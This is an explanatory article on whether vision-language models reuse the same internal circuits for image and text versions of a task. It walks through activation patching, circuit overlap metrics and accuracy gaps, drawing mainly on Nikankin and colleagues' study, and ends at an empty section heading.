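# Do vision-language models use the same internal circuits for image and text versions of one task?

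## What it means to reuse a circuit across images and text

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Without an image, it works much like an ordinary language model, so the same task can be given to it with an image or in text alone. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) constructed five such tasks. In the text version of their counting task, the model gets a list, "book tree book cup cup ball tree", and has to say how many times "tree" occurs. In the image version, it gets a picture of objects and has to say how many are trees.

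Counting the trees in a written list and counting the trees in a picture are the text and image variants of one task. If a model answers "2" to both, the answers don't show how it counted. It may have found the trees in the list with one set of internal parts and the trees in the picture with another. Or it may have converted the list and the picture into a common form and counted with the same machinery. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, has methods for telling these cases apart, but "the same machinery" first needs a more precise definition.

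### From a picture to an answer

A common way to build a VLM is to attach an image encoder to a language model that already exists. The result is an adapter model, and the language model inside it is its backbone. LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), is a simple specimen. Its image encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), each of which describes one patch of the picture. A language model cannot use these vectors as they stand, because it expects word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words or pieces of words. LLaVA therefore multiplies the encoder's output by a trained matrix:

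H = W · Z

Here Z holds the patch vectors, W is the matrix, and H holds the resulting visual tokens, which have as many dimensions as the word embeddings. The model places the visual tokens in one sequence with the text tokens of the question. A stack of decoder layers then processes the whole sequence, and each layer applies the same weights to visual and text tokens. At the last token, the decoder produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The model answers "2" if that token has the highest score.

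Liu and colleagues trained this arrangement in two stages. In the first, they froze the encoder and the language model and trained only W, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. They compare this stage to training a visual tokenizer that fits the frozen language model. In the second, they also updated the language model's weights. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents LLaVA as the minimal version of this design, with a small multi-layer network in place of the single matrix.

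So after the first stage, an image can only use parts that formed while the backbone was learning from text, but these may not be the same parts that the equivalent text uses. Both variants pass through every decoder layer, so every adapter model reuses all of them in a trivial sense. The question is which parts of those layers affect the answer.

*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) defines native models as those trained from scratch on all modalities at once, without a pre-trained language model or image encoder. Early-fusion native models have hardly any image-specific machinery. They cut a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and a single linear layer converts each patch into a token. Late-fusion native models have a separate image encoder, also trained from scratch.

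Other authors define native models more loosely. Nikankin and colleagues studied Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Gemma 3, which all have the adapter architecture. Qwen2-VL's decoder began with the weights of a text-only model, but Gemma 3's decoder was trained on images from the start. Gemma 3 is not native by the strict definition, because its image encoder is pre-trained. It is still a useful case because its decoder had no earlier text-only stage of training in which circuits could form.

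### Heads, neurons and positions

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) supplied much of the vocabulary for describing the decoder's internal workings. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result back in, which lets early layers pass information to later ones.

Two kinds of part do the reading and adding. Attention heads move information between positions. If x_j is the vector at position j, a head adds to position i the sum

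Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V · x_j

The weights A_ij determine which positions the head reads from, and the two matrices determine what it takes from them and in what form it writes the result. The second half of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose neurons work within one position. Each neuron's activation is a single number. The model multiplies it by a fixed vector for that neuron and adds the product to the stream. Here, a component means one attention head or one MLP neuron.

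The position where a component acts matters as much as the component itself. Nikankin and colleagues divide each prompt into data positions (the list or picture), query positions (the question), and the last position, where the model produces its answer. In the counting task, the query is worded almost identically in both variants, and only the data change between text and image. Information from a picture can reach the last position directly, if a head there attends to the visual tokens, or through the question, if earlier heads first copy it into the query tokens. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that both routes exist in the same model. Because a head may contribute to the answer at one position but not at another, some analyses, called position-aware, treat head 4 of layer 20 at a query token and the same head at the last token as two components.

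A circuit is a small set of components that can reproduce most of a model's behaviour on a task. Definitions often add that the set should be minimal, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that researchers typically test only whether it is sufficient. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) describes how work on language models has converged on circuits made of edges, the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. Nikankin and colleagues instead compare lists of components, which could miss differences in how those components are connected.

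### Finding a circuit by patching

The basic tool for finding the components that matter is activation patching, which means replacing an internal activation with one from another run and observing how the output changes. In this example, the original prompt is the list with two trees. A counterfactual prompt has the same form but a different correct answer. Here it is "book tree book tree cup ball tree", which has three trees. We run the model on the counterfactual and save its activations. We then run it on the original, but overwrite the output of one head at the last position with the saved value. The numbers below are invented.

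| Run | Logit of "2" | Logit of "3" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt (two trees) | 14.0 | 11.0 | +3.0 |
| Counterfactual prompt (three trees) | 10.5 | 13.5 | −3.0 |
| Original, head A patched | 12.5 | 12.0 | +0.5 |
| Original, head B patched | 13.9 | 11.1 | +2.8 |

Switching from the original to the counterfactual changes the difference by 6.0. Patching head A alone changes it by 2.5, about 42 percent of that, so head A carries much of the information about the count. Patching head B changes it by 0.2, so head B is probably not part of the circuit.

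Patching from the counterfactual into the original run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, tests whether a component is necessary. Patching from the original into the counterfactual run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the right answer. The two tests can give different results. If an answer needs heads C and D together, noising either head impairs the answer, but denoising only one has no effect.

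Patching also reveals only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Both lists above come with a question about number, so a head that detects that the answer should be a number behaves the same in both runs. Patching misses that head, however much the model depends on it. Any claim that two circuits overlap therefore holds only relative to the counterfactual prompts used to find them.

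The procedure for the image variant is the same, with two pictures in place of two lists, and it produces a second set of components to compare with the first. A large VLM has far too many components to patch one by one, so in practice researchers estimate the effects with gradients (attribution patching). They also check how much of the model's performance each circuit retains on its own (faithfulness) and measure how much the two sets overlap (intersection over union).

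### Three senses of "the same"

Once both circuits have been found, we can ask three questions about them, and a yes to one doesn't settle the others. The first is whether the circuits contain the same components, and the second is whether they do the same job, whatever their components. Nikankin and colleagues treat these as a structural and a functional question, and credit the idea to the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis. The third is whether the model's vectors for the picture resemble its vectors for the list, which is a question about representations.

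Different components can perform the same function. Suppose head A copies the count to the last position for lists, and head E does so for pictures. The two circuits share no heads, but if E could replace A on a list, the model would still give the same answer. Something similar happens within text-only models. When researchers disable a head that copies the right name into the answer, a backup head that normally doesn't contribute may take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups restore about 70 percent of the lost effect.

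The same components can also perform different functions on images and text. An attention head copies information from whatever it attends to. When a model counts trees, a head might attend to the tokens for "tree" in a list and pass on something useful, but attend to patches of sky in a picture. The head would be active in both cases but contribute to the count only for the list.

The similarity of two representations does not show whether the model uses them in the same way. Researchers often compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vector has three entries and the next head reads only the first, which holds the count. If the list gives (2, 5, 0) and the picture gives (2, 0, 5), the cosine similarity is only 4/29, or about 0.14, but the head reads a 2 in both cases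 and does the same thing with it. If the list gives (2, 10, 0) and the picture gives (3, 10, 0), the similarity is above 0.99, but the answers differ. Elhage and colleagues point out more generally that one could rotate the vectors in the residual stream, along with all the matrices that read and write them, without changing the model's behaviour.

The model may also compute two similar vectors in different ways. For example, neurons in an early layer might compute the count for a list, and attention heads in a much later layer might compute it for a picture, but both could produce the same vector.

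### Precedents in text-only models

There was some reason to expect reuse, because researchers had already found it across different tasks and across languages. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT2-Medium. In indirect object identification, a sentence mentions two people, one of them then gives something to someone, and the model has to name the other person. In Colored Objects, the prompt describes several objects and the model has to give the colour of one of them. Both of these seemingly unrelated tasks require the model to pick one item from the context and copy it. Of the 32 most important heads across the two circuits, 25 (78 percent) were in both. Overlap varies between tasks. The circuit that the smaller GPT2 uses to complete a span of years, so that the end year comes after the start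 year, shares essentially no heads with the circuit for indirect object identification.

In the name task, inhibition heads steer copying away from the wrong answer. These heads fall outside the overlap. They were also active on colours, but they spread their signal over both right and wrong answers and slightly hurt performance. When Merullo and colleagues intervened on four heads to make them behave as they do in the name task, accuracy on colours rose from 49.6 to 93.7 percent. This result is better evidence for a common mechanism than the 78 percent overlap, which depends on the threshold for counting a head as important. The researchers concede that they have no exact way to measure overlap.

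Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, gave the name task to the multilingual model BLOOM in English and Chinese and recorded how often each head was highly active. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages, compared with 0.48 between the English name task and an unrelated English task. They also found largely the same algorithm in two separately trained models, the English GPT2-small and the Chinese CPM, which shows that circuits can function alike without sharing any parts.

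Their last experiment tested the past tense, in which English verbs change form and Chinese verbs do not. In the small multilingual model Qwen2-0.5B, disabling the MLPs of the last few layers cut the share of English prompts on which the model ranked the correct verb first from 58 to 18 percent. The Chinese share fell only from 25 to 24 percent, though it had less room to fall.

It is hard to predict how much of this should carry over to pictures. English and Chinese both reach the model as tokens from one vocabulary, but an adapter model receives a picture as a long sequence of vectors from a separately trained encoder. The decoder may also process pictures and text at different depths. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) finds that three adapter models process text data in early layers and retrieve visual information only in late ones. If that holds generally, a component that handles a list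 in text might be in too early a layer to help with a picture.

### What depends on the answer

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that methods for tracing circuits are much further along for text than for images. It would therefore be useful to know whether an explanation found on text also holds for images. Here the different senses of "the same" have different practical consequences. Suppose an engineer finds and disables the neurons a model uses to recall a private fact about a named person. If a photograph of that person brings up the fact through the same neurons, the fix covers both. If other neurons do the same job for photographs, the engineer's explanation is still roughly right, but the fix doesn't cover photographs. Zhang and colleagues similarly hope that knowing which mechanisms languages share could help anticipate failures in one language from those in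 another.

VLMs tend to be more accurate on text than on equivalent images, a pattern that *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats as well established. If the image and text circuits perform the same computation at most positions and different computations at a few, those few positions are the natural place to look for the cause of the accuracy gap.

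## Matched image and text tasks and the accuracy gap

To compare how a model handles images and text, researchers need pairs of prompts that ideally differ only in format. Such pairs are hard to build. If an image is harder than its matching text for a reason other than format, that will affect both the accuracy gap and any comparison of the circuits.

### Five paired tasks

Nikankin and colleagues use five tasks, each with questions about data that the model gets as text or as an image. Every question ends with an instruction to answer in a single word or number.

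| Task | Data as text | Data as image | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | "book tree book cup cup ball tree" | A generated picture of objects | How many are trees? |
| Arithmetic | "56 + 14" | The calculation in black on white | What is the result? |
| Colour by position | A green, a yellow, a yellow and a cyan object, in that order | A rendered scene with four coloured objects | What colour is the third object from the left? |
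| Factual recall | "Dennis Rodman" | A photograph of him | What sport does this athlete play? |
| Sentiment | "A child runs through a field of daisies, laughter echoing in the sunshine" | A generated picture of the scene | Is the scene happy, sad or neutral? |

For counting, the researchers generated images with a version of Stable Diffusion and checked each one by hand, because image generators often draw the wrong number of objects. The scenes for colour by position are from CLEVR, an existing dataset of rendered images of simple coloured shapes. The photographs of athletes, musicians and landmarks are from Wikimedia Commons. For each name, the researchers kept the photograph, out of ten candidates, that best matched the name according to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text. They also removed photographs that give away the answer, such as a basketball player holding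 a basketball. For sentiment, ChatGPT wrote 120 scene descriptions for each mood, and the image generator Flux drew them.

The circuit search also requires each position to hold the same kind of token in every prompt, because it averages each component's effect at each position over many prompts. All lists in the counting task therefore contain seven objects, and all numbers in the arithmetic task have two digits. The word "Consider" and the name that follows it must together take up five tokens. The researchers cut the sentiment descriptions to 20 tokens, even mid-sentence, and dropped shorter ones. They also dropped scenes with colour words that a model splits into several tokens, which left Pixtral with 472 text prompts for colour by position, while the other two models had 1,865.

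As a result, the tasks match better than the individual prompts do. The counting task has 1,524 lists but at most 383 pictures. Factual recall has 1,265 photographs but only 416 to 454 names, depending on the model, so most of the photographs show people and places that don't appear in the text prompts. Part of the accuracy gap on factual recall could come from testing different people and places.

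### Accuracy on the five tasks

The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Nikankin and colleagues measured, first for text and then for images.

| Model | Counting | Arithmetic | Colour by position | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 79.3 / 70.9 | 99.2 / 67.6 | 86.8 / 74.2 | 73.5 / 68.1 | 97.4 / 92.6 |
| Pixtral-12B | 49.3 / 66.1 | 25.7 / 22.7 | 77.4 / 80.6 | 83.4 / 45.0 | 98.3 / 69.7 |
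| Gemma-3-12B | 89.3 / 73.4 | 99.0 / 87.5 | 76.1 / 46.0 | 80.7 / 66.5 | 98.7 / 92.6 |

Accuracy is higher on text in 13 of the 15 cells, and the average lead for text over all 15 is about 13 points. Both exceptions are Pixtral's, which counts objects in pictures much better than words in lists and is slightly better at naming colours from pictures than from text. Pixtral gets only about a quarter of the calculations right in either form.

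The gap between image and text accuracy is largest on a different task in each model: arithmetic for Qwen2-VL, factual recall for Pixtral and colour by position for Gemma 3. Images therefore don't seem to make all tasks harder to the same degree. Gemma 3's decoder was trained on images from the start, yet the model has the largest average gap of the three, at nearly 16 points.

### What differs besides the format

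In the image version of the arithmetic task, the model has to read the digits before it can calculate. Qwen2-VL's accuracy falls from 99.2 percent on the text version to 67.6 percent on the image version, but the scores alone don't show whether it misread the numbers or miscalculated.

Counting has a similar problem, because a list is already separated into items, while in a picture the model has to find where one object ends and the next begins. For colour by position, the text names the colours from left to right, so the third object from the left is the third in the list. In the CLEVR scene, the model has to infer that order from the objects' positions.

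In factual recall, the text version names the person, but the image version requires the model to recognise him from a photograph before it can recall anything about him. If the model gives the wrong sport for Dennis Rodman, it may have failed to recognise his face, even if it can recall his sport when given his name. Names can also contain hints, since the language of a landmark's name often suggests its country. The researchers checked only the photographs for giveaways.

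The sentiment pairs differ in content as well. The sentence about the daisies mentions laughter, which a picture can only suggest through the child's face. The image generator also has to add details the sentence leaves out, such as the weather or the child's clothes, and these can change the mood.

These differences affect the circuits as well as the scores. A circuit for arithmetic in pictures has to include the components that read the digits, which the text circuit doesn't need. The paired tasks therefore produce somewhat different circuits even if the model does the calculation in exactly the same way for both.

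### From IsoBench to newer models

*IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure the gap. It presented 1,887 problems from mathematics, science, graph algorithms and chess, each as one image and in at least one text version. GPT-4 Turbo scored 18.7 points higher with text, Gemini 1.0 Pro 14.9 and Claude 3 Opus 28.7. These models are now several generations old, and the comparison somewhat favoured text because it compared the best of several text versions with a single image.

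IsoBench also shows how much the choice of text matters. One task was to say who had won a game of chess. GPT-4 Turbo was right 85.7 percent of the time from the list of moves, 54.3 percent from a picture of the final board, and only 50.4 percent from two text notations for the final position. The 35-point gap between texts about the same games was larger than the gap between the list of moves and the picture. For the science questions, Fu and colleagues first had GPT-4 describe the figures, but its descriptions often included reasoning and extra knowledge that made the questions easier, so one of the researchers wrote the descriptions by hand.

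*SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) used fields that already have two standard notations instead of relying on descriptions. A chess position can be a board or a line of code, a molecule a diagram or a string of symbols, a piece of music a staff or letters, and a graph a drawing or a matrix. This was meant to prevent what the paper calls "confounding by modality", where the task changes along with the format. GPT-5 scored 80.4 percent on text and 63.2 percent on images, while Gemma-3-12B scored 45.8 percent on text and 40.1 percent on images. The gap depended heavily on the field. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 97.4 percent of the graph questions correctly from matrices and 39.4 percent from drawings, but GPT-5 did slightly better on chess from the board than from the code. A few small models did better on images overall.

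Tang and colleagues also checked how often a model gave the same answer to both versions of a question. Each question has four options. Two unrelated solvers, each right with probability p, would therefore agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²/3

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same one of the three wrong options. With GPT-5's two accuracies in place of the single p, unrelated solvers would agree on about 53 percent of questions. The highest agreement those accuracies allow is about 83 percent. GPT-5's actual agreement was 62.7 percent, closer to the figure for unrelated solvers. The excess over 53 percent is weak evidence of a common mechanism, because some questions are probably easy in both forms, and separate mechanisms would tend to agree on those too.

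*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether misreading explains the gap, using pictures of text and counting only questions that a model could transcribe without error. Most of the 15 models still did better on text. Gemma-3-12B transcribed a set of newly written systems of equations perfectly, but solved 84 percent of them as text and 76 percent as images. Misreading therefore probably doesn't explain all of Gemma 3's gap on arithmetic either, although a model that transcribes a picture correctly on request may not read it as well while solving the problem. On the same equations, Claude Haiku 4.5 did about equally well in both forms, and the small InternVL3-2B did better on images, solving 33.3 percent compared with 14 percent as text. Most models also did better when the text in the picture was coloured instead of black, which should make no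 difference to the problem.

Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent measurement in *TokenSwap*. They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and replaced words for visible things with pictures, on average 4.6 per question. All 42 models did worse with the pictures, by 19.6 points on average. The gap was 22.3 points for Qwen2-VL-7B, 8.5 for GPT-5.2, 6.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 5.7 for Claude Opus 4.6. The average gap was 10.1 points for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, and 25.5 for the others.

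Hua and colleagues ran two controls on nine of the models. To test whether the many tokens that pictures add to a prompt lower accuracy, they first restored the original text and added blank white images. Accuracy stayed within one point of the text-only score, so the length of the prompt isn't the cause of the gap. They then replaced the words with pictures of the same words. Seven of the nine models lost between 0.4 and 7 points, much less than they lost with natural pictures. For these models, most of the gap seems to come from recognising what a picture shows. The other two models, both weak, lost nearly as much as they did with natural pictures.

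The small gaps in the strongest models may partly reflect how the questions were selected and how ambiguous the pictures were. Hua and colleagues kept a question only if Gemini 2.0 Flash answered it correctly both as text and with captions in place of the pictures. They did not require a correct answer from the pictures, which may have tilted the selection towards text. When they used GPT-5-mini as the filter instead, the ranking of nine models stayed the same, but the smallest gap, Gemini 3 Flash's, grew from 4.2 to 7.7 points. Two people who chose the intended concept for each picture from four options were right about 90 percent of the time. A typical question has four or five pictures, so ambiguous pictures could account for part of a gap of five or six points.

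Some large gaps also favour images. On the questions about culture in *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), GPT-4o scored 63.4 percent on a text version and 92 percent on a version with pictures. It answered 60.8 percent correctly in both versions, so it rarely missed a question with the picture that it got right in text. The gap is most likely due to extra clues in the pictures rather than GPT-4o being generally better at processing images than text.

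The gap persists in models from early 2026, although it is much smaller in the strongest ones. Circuit research needs access to a model's internals and has mostly used open models about the size of Qwen2-VL-7B, where the gap is still wide.

### From accuracy to mechanism

Discussions of cross-modal consistency sometimes conflate behaviour and mechanism. *XModBench* (2025) cites an earlier definition in which a consistent model applies the same internal reasoning to equivalent inputs and therefore gives consistent results. But consistent results don't show that the internal reasoning is the same, because two separate circuits can give the same answers. Pixtral's nearly equal arithmetic scores, 25.7 and 22.7 percent, don't show this either, since the model could be failing for different reasons on the image and text versions.

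Unequal accuracy doesn't show that the circuits are separate either. Qwen2-VL counts correctly in 79.3 percent of lists and 70.9 percent of pictures. If it used the same counting circuit for both, but misidentified the objects in about 11 percent of the pictures and always answered wrongly when it did, its accuracy on pictures would be 0.89 × 79.3, or about 71 percent, which is what Nikankin and colleagues measured. A separate, slightly worse circuit for counting in pictures would produce the same score.

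## How many components the two circuits share

For each of their three models and five tasks, Nikankin and colleagues found one circuit for the text variant and one for the image variant, then measured how many components the two shared. The average overlap was low, at 18 percent. This figure depends on how they scored components, what cutoff they used to include a component in a circuit, and how they matched a list of words with a grid of image patches.

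### Scoring every component

The researchers set aside a quarter of the prompts for each variant to test each finished circuit on prompts not used in the search. For sentiment in Qwen2-VL, this left only 174 text prompts for the search. They paired each prompt with a random counterfactual with a different answer. For factual recall, the counterfactual always asks the same question, so a prompt about Dennis Rodman is paired with one about another athlete, not a landmark.

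The quantity they tracked is the logit difference:

LD = logit of the right answer − logit of the counterfactual's answer

The measure is computed on only the first token of an answer. All three models split numbers into digits, so for 56 + 14 that token is the "7" of "70". The researchers checked that the counterfactual's answer starts with a different digit. The arithmetic circuits are therefore only for the first digit of the result.

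The logit difference can also be positive when the model answers wrongly. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 12, the counterfactual's answer has 9, and a third number has 13. The model gives the third number, but the logit difference is still +3. This matters for Pixtral, which gets only about a quarter of the calculations right. Its arithmetic circuits explain why it prefers the right answer to one particular wrong answer, but they don't fully explain how it calculates.

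Attribution patching estimates how much patching each component would change LD. The gradient of LD with respect to a component's activation is the rate at which LD changes for small changes in that activation. The method multiplies this gradient by the change that patching would make to the activation. A single backward pass computes the gradients for all components.

The weakness of this shortcut is that a gradient describes only small changes. If a neuron's effect has levelled off at its current activation, the gradient there is close to zero, even though replacing the activation altogether would change the answer. Nikankin and colleagues therefore used a version with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several inputs between the two prompts. The score of component u for one pair of prompts is

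E(u) = | (a′ − a) · (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄ + g₅) / 5 |

Here a is the component's activation on the original prompt and a′ its activation on the counterfactual. Each gᵢ is the gradient of LD with respect to the component's activation when the model receives the input

e′ + (i/5)(e − e′)

where e and e′ are the embeddings of the original and the counterfactual. The first input lies a fifth of the way from the counterfactual to the original, and the fifth is the original itself. The inputs in between are not real prompts. In a list they contain vectors partway between "cup" and "tree", and in a picture they blend the visual tokens of two pictures.

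Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on the original and 1 on the counterfactual, and the five gradients are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Their average is 0.3, so the score is |(1 − 4) × 0.3| = 0.9. Using only the gradient at the original would give 0.6. Each component's final score is its average score over all prompts in the search.

Because of the absolute value, a component scores highly whether it pushes the model towards the right answer or away from it. A head that raises the right answer's logit on lists but lowers it on pictures can therefore end up in both circuits and count as shared, so the method may overstate how much of the mechanism the two variants share.

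### Where a circuit ends

The scores give a ranking, and a circuit is the top part of it. To decide how much of the ranking to include, the researchers tried the top 0.1 percent of components, then 0.5 percent, then whole percentages from 1 upwards, and measured the faithfulness of each candidate on the prompts they had set aside. They ran the model on a prompt but overwrote every component outside the candidate circuit with its activation from the counterfactual. Faithfulness is the average over prompts of

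F = (LD with only the circuit intact − LD with nothing intact) / (LD of the full model − LD with nothing intact)

Suppose the full model has an LD of +3.0, and overwriting every component lowers it to −3.0, the model's LD on the counterfactual. If the LD is +2.1 with only the circuit intact, then F = 5.1/6.0 = 0.85. Nikankin and colleagues accepted the smallest candidate circuit with a faithfulness above 80 percent. The table below gives each circuit's size as a percentage of all components, first for text and then for images.

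| Model | Counting | Arithmetic | Colour by position | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 5 / 8 | 1 / 3 | 2 / 8 | 2 / 8 | 2 / 10 |
| Pixtral-12B | 7 / 20 | 6 / 7 | 5 / 20 | 5 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5 / 20 | 2 / 5 | 2 / 7 | 5 / 20 | 10 / 20 |

The image circuit is larger than the text circuit in every cell of the table except Pixtral's sentiment task, where both contain 20 percent of the components. On average, the text circuits in the table contain about 5 percent of the components and the image circuits about 13 percent. A footnote gives averages of 7 and 15 percent instead, and the researchers don't explain the difference. It is small but affects any calculation that uses these sizes.

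They attribute the larger image circuits to images having more tokens, since the same head at fifty patches counts as fifty components. But more tokens also mean more components to choose from, so the number of tokens explains why an image circuit has more components, but less clearly why it has a larger percentage of those available.

Averaging scores over prompts may be another cause. The third word in a list is always an object, but the same patch may show a tree in one picture and empty background in the next. A head that processes trees wherever they appear then gets a moderate score at many patches instead of a high score at a few. The arithmetic images always show the calculation in the centre, and arithmetic has the smallest image circuit in all three models. This is only weak evidence for the explanation, because the text circuits for arithmetic are also small in two of the models.

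Some image circuits may be larger than they need to be. Eight of the 30 circuits contain exactly 20 percent of the components and none contains between 10 and 20 percent, so the researchers seem to have used coarser steps for large circuits than their description of the method suggests. Pixtral's image circuit for factual recall has a faithfulness of 94.6 percent and Gemma 3's has 92.8 percent, both far above the threshold. If the researchers had tried every whole percentage, they would probably have found smaller circuits that still passed.

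### Matching a list with a picture

Each component belongs to a particular token position, so comparing two circuits requires a rule for matching positions. The answer position is easy to match because each prompt has only one last token. The question has nearly the same wording in both variants, so its tokens can be paired too. For example, head 4 of layer 20 counts as shared if it appears in both circuits at the token "many".

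Data positions can't be paired this way, because no image patch corresponds to the third word of a list. Here, Nikankin and colleagues ignored position and compared only which heads and neurons appear in each circuit. A neuron in the text circuit at the word "tree" counts as shared if it is in the image circuit at any patch.

They then calculated the intersection over union (IoU), the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Image prompts contain some special tokens that text prompts lack, so the result can depend slightly on which prompt serves as the template. The researchers calculated it both ways and took the average:

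IoU = ½ · ( |T* ∩ I| / |T* ∪ I| + |T ∩ I*| / |T ∪ I*| )

T is the text circuit and I is the image circuit. T* is the text circuit with its positions mapped to those of the image prompt, and I* is the image circuit with its positions mapped to those of the text prompt.

They did this separately for attention heads and MLP neurons, because a model has far more neurons than heads and the neurons would otherwise almost entirely determine the result. Suppose each circuit has 100 heads and 10,000 neurons, and the two have 60 heads and 1,000 neurons in common. The IoU is 60/140, or 0.43, for the heads and 1,000/19,000, or 0.05, for the neurons. Pooling them would give 0.055, which hides the large overlap between the heads. The average of the two separate scores is 0.24. This average gives heads and neurons equal weight, so an overlap of 24 percent doesn't mean that 24 percent of the components are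 in both circuits. Moderate overlap in both heads and neurons could also produce the same average.

### Chance level and ceiling

Two large circuits will have some components in common even if they have nothing to do with each other. To correct for this, Nikankin and colleagues drew random sets of components with the same sizes as the two circuits, measured their IoU, and rescaled:

normalised IoU = (IoU − IoU of random sets) / (1 − IoU of random sets)

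A score of 0 means that the circuits overlap as much as random sets do, and 1 means that they are identical.

The researchers don't work out what this scale implies for circuits of different sizes, but simple arithmetic gives a good idea. If two random sets hold shares a and b of all components, we can expect them to have a share ab in common, and the union is a + b − ab. The expected IoU is therefore about

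ab / (a + b − ab)

With the footnote's average sizes of 7 and 15 percent, the overlap expected by chance is 0.0105/0.2095, or about 0.05, so the correction is small.

The unequal sizes matter more because they limit the IoU. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller circuit, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one, so the IoU can't exceed the smaller size divided by the larger. For sizes of 7 and 15 percent, even if the image circuit contained every component of the text circuit, the IoU would be only about 0.47 and the normalised IoU about 0.44. The normalisation corrects for chance but not for this limit, so most of these pairs can't reach a score of 1.

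Suppose a model has 10,000 components, with 700 in its text circuit and 1,500 in its image circuit. The next table shows both measures for different numbers of shared components.

| Components in both circuits | Share of the text circuit | IoU | Normalised IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 (chance) | 15% | 0.05 | 0 |
| 310 | 44% | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 641 | 92% | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 700 (maximum) | 100% | 0.47 | 0.44 |

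At these sizes, a normalised IoU of 0.12 would mean that 44 percent of the text circuit's components are also in the image circuit. If both circuits had 700 components, the same score would mean that about 26 percent of each circuit's components are also in the other.

The ceiling also differs between tasks and models. For sentiment in Qwen2-VL, the circuit sizes are 2 and 10 percent, so the IoU cannot exceed 0.2. For sentiment in Pixtral, both circuits are the same size, so the IoU can reach 1. The average ceiling over the 15 pairs in the table of circuit sizes is about 0.4. Differences in IoU between tasks or models may therefore partly reflect how closely the circuit sizes match.

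These figures apply to whole circuits, but Nikankin and colleagues calculated the overlap separately at the data, query and answer positions. To find the ceiling for each, we would need the sizes of the three sub-circuits, which the published table doesn't give and which could differ a lot from the overall sizes. At the answer position, for example, both variants have one token, so the image's extra tokens don't enlarge the image sub-circuit there, and the ceiling may be well above 0.47.

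Even when two circuits are the same size, their measured overlap depends on the cut-off, which sets how many top-ranked components are kept. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared two rankings of the attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, each made with its own set of prompts. The same head came first in both. Only about a third of the top three to eight heads were shared, but the overlap levelled off at 80 to 85 percent from about the top 40 onwards.

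### Overlap at the three positions

The normalised IoU was close to zero at the data positions for every model and task. It averaged 12 percent at the query positions, where it was low throughout, and 38 percent at the answer position, where it varied considerably between tasks. Gemma 3 had no more overlap at the data positions than the other two models, although its decoder was trained on images and text together from the start. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that joint training does not by itself lead a model to use one circuit for both images and text.

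The introduction of their paper describes the overall figure of 18 percent as the average share of components common to both modalities. This is probably an average of the three positions rather than a count over the whole circuits, since the mean of 0, 12 and 38 is about 17. If so, the single token at the answer position counts as much as the entire image.

Low overlap at the data positions is expected, because the components there process words in one case and image patches in the other. But the near-zero score may also be partly due to a difference in size between the two sub-circuits. Ignoring position means counting every head and neuron that matters at any patch, and a picture has many patches. Suppose the image sub-circuit contains half of all heads and neurons, while the text sub-circuit contains 5 percent. Even if the image sub-circuit included every component of the text sub-circuit,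 the IoU would be only 0.1, compared with 0.05 by chance. The normalised score would then be under 0.06, which would look like no overlap at all. Whether this happened depends on the actual sizes of the two sub-circuits. Swapping the data sub-circuits also ruins performance, which is better evidence that they differ.

At the answer position, both circuits do a similar job: they turn the model's intermediate result into a number, a colour or a country. If the sub-circuits there were fairly small and equal in size, a score of 38 percent would mean that they share a little over half of their components. If their sizes differed as much as those of the whole circuits, the same score would mean that about nine tenths of the smaller sub-circuit also belongs to the larger one. Either way, the researchers' description of the whole circuits as "largely disjoint" understates the overlap at this position.

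These results seem much lower than the 78 percent that Merullo and colleagues found for two different text tasks in GPT2-Medium, but that comparison counted only attention heads. Counting finer units tends to lower the overlap. For example, two circuits that use different neurons in the same MLP layer overlap if we count layers but not if we count neurons. The two figures therefore don't show that counting words and counting objects have less in common than naming a person and naming a colour.

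An overlap figure also counts all components equally, although some matter much more than others. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* tested this by dividing the heads from six pairs of settings into those selected by both settings and those selected by only one. For the three pairs that used attention from the question's tokens to select heads, the model depended on the shared heads more than on random heads from the same layers. It showed no such dependence on any of the sets specific to one setting. Those sets were smaller (9 to 65 heads, compared with 35 to 91 for the shared sets), so their effects may have been harder to detect. If the same pattern holds for text and images, even a modest overlap could contain much of what the task requires.

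### Different components for the same question

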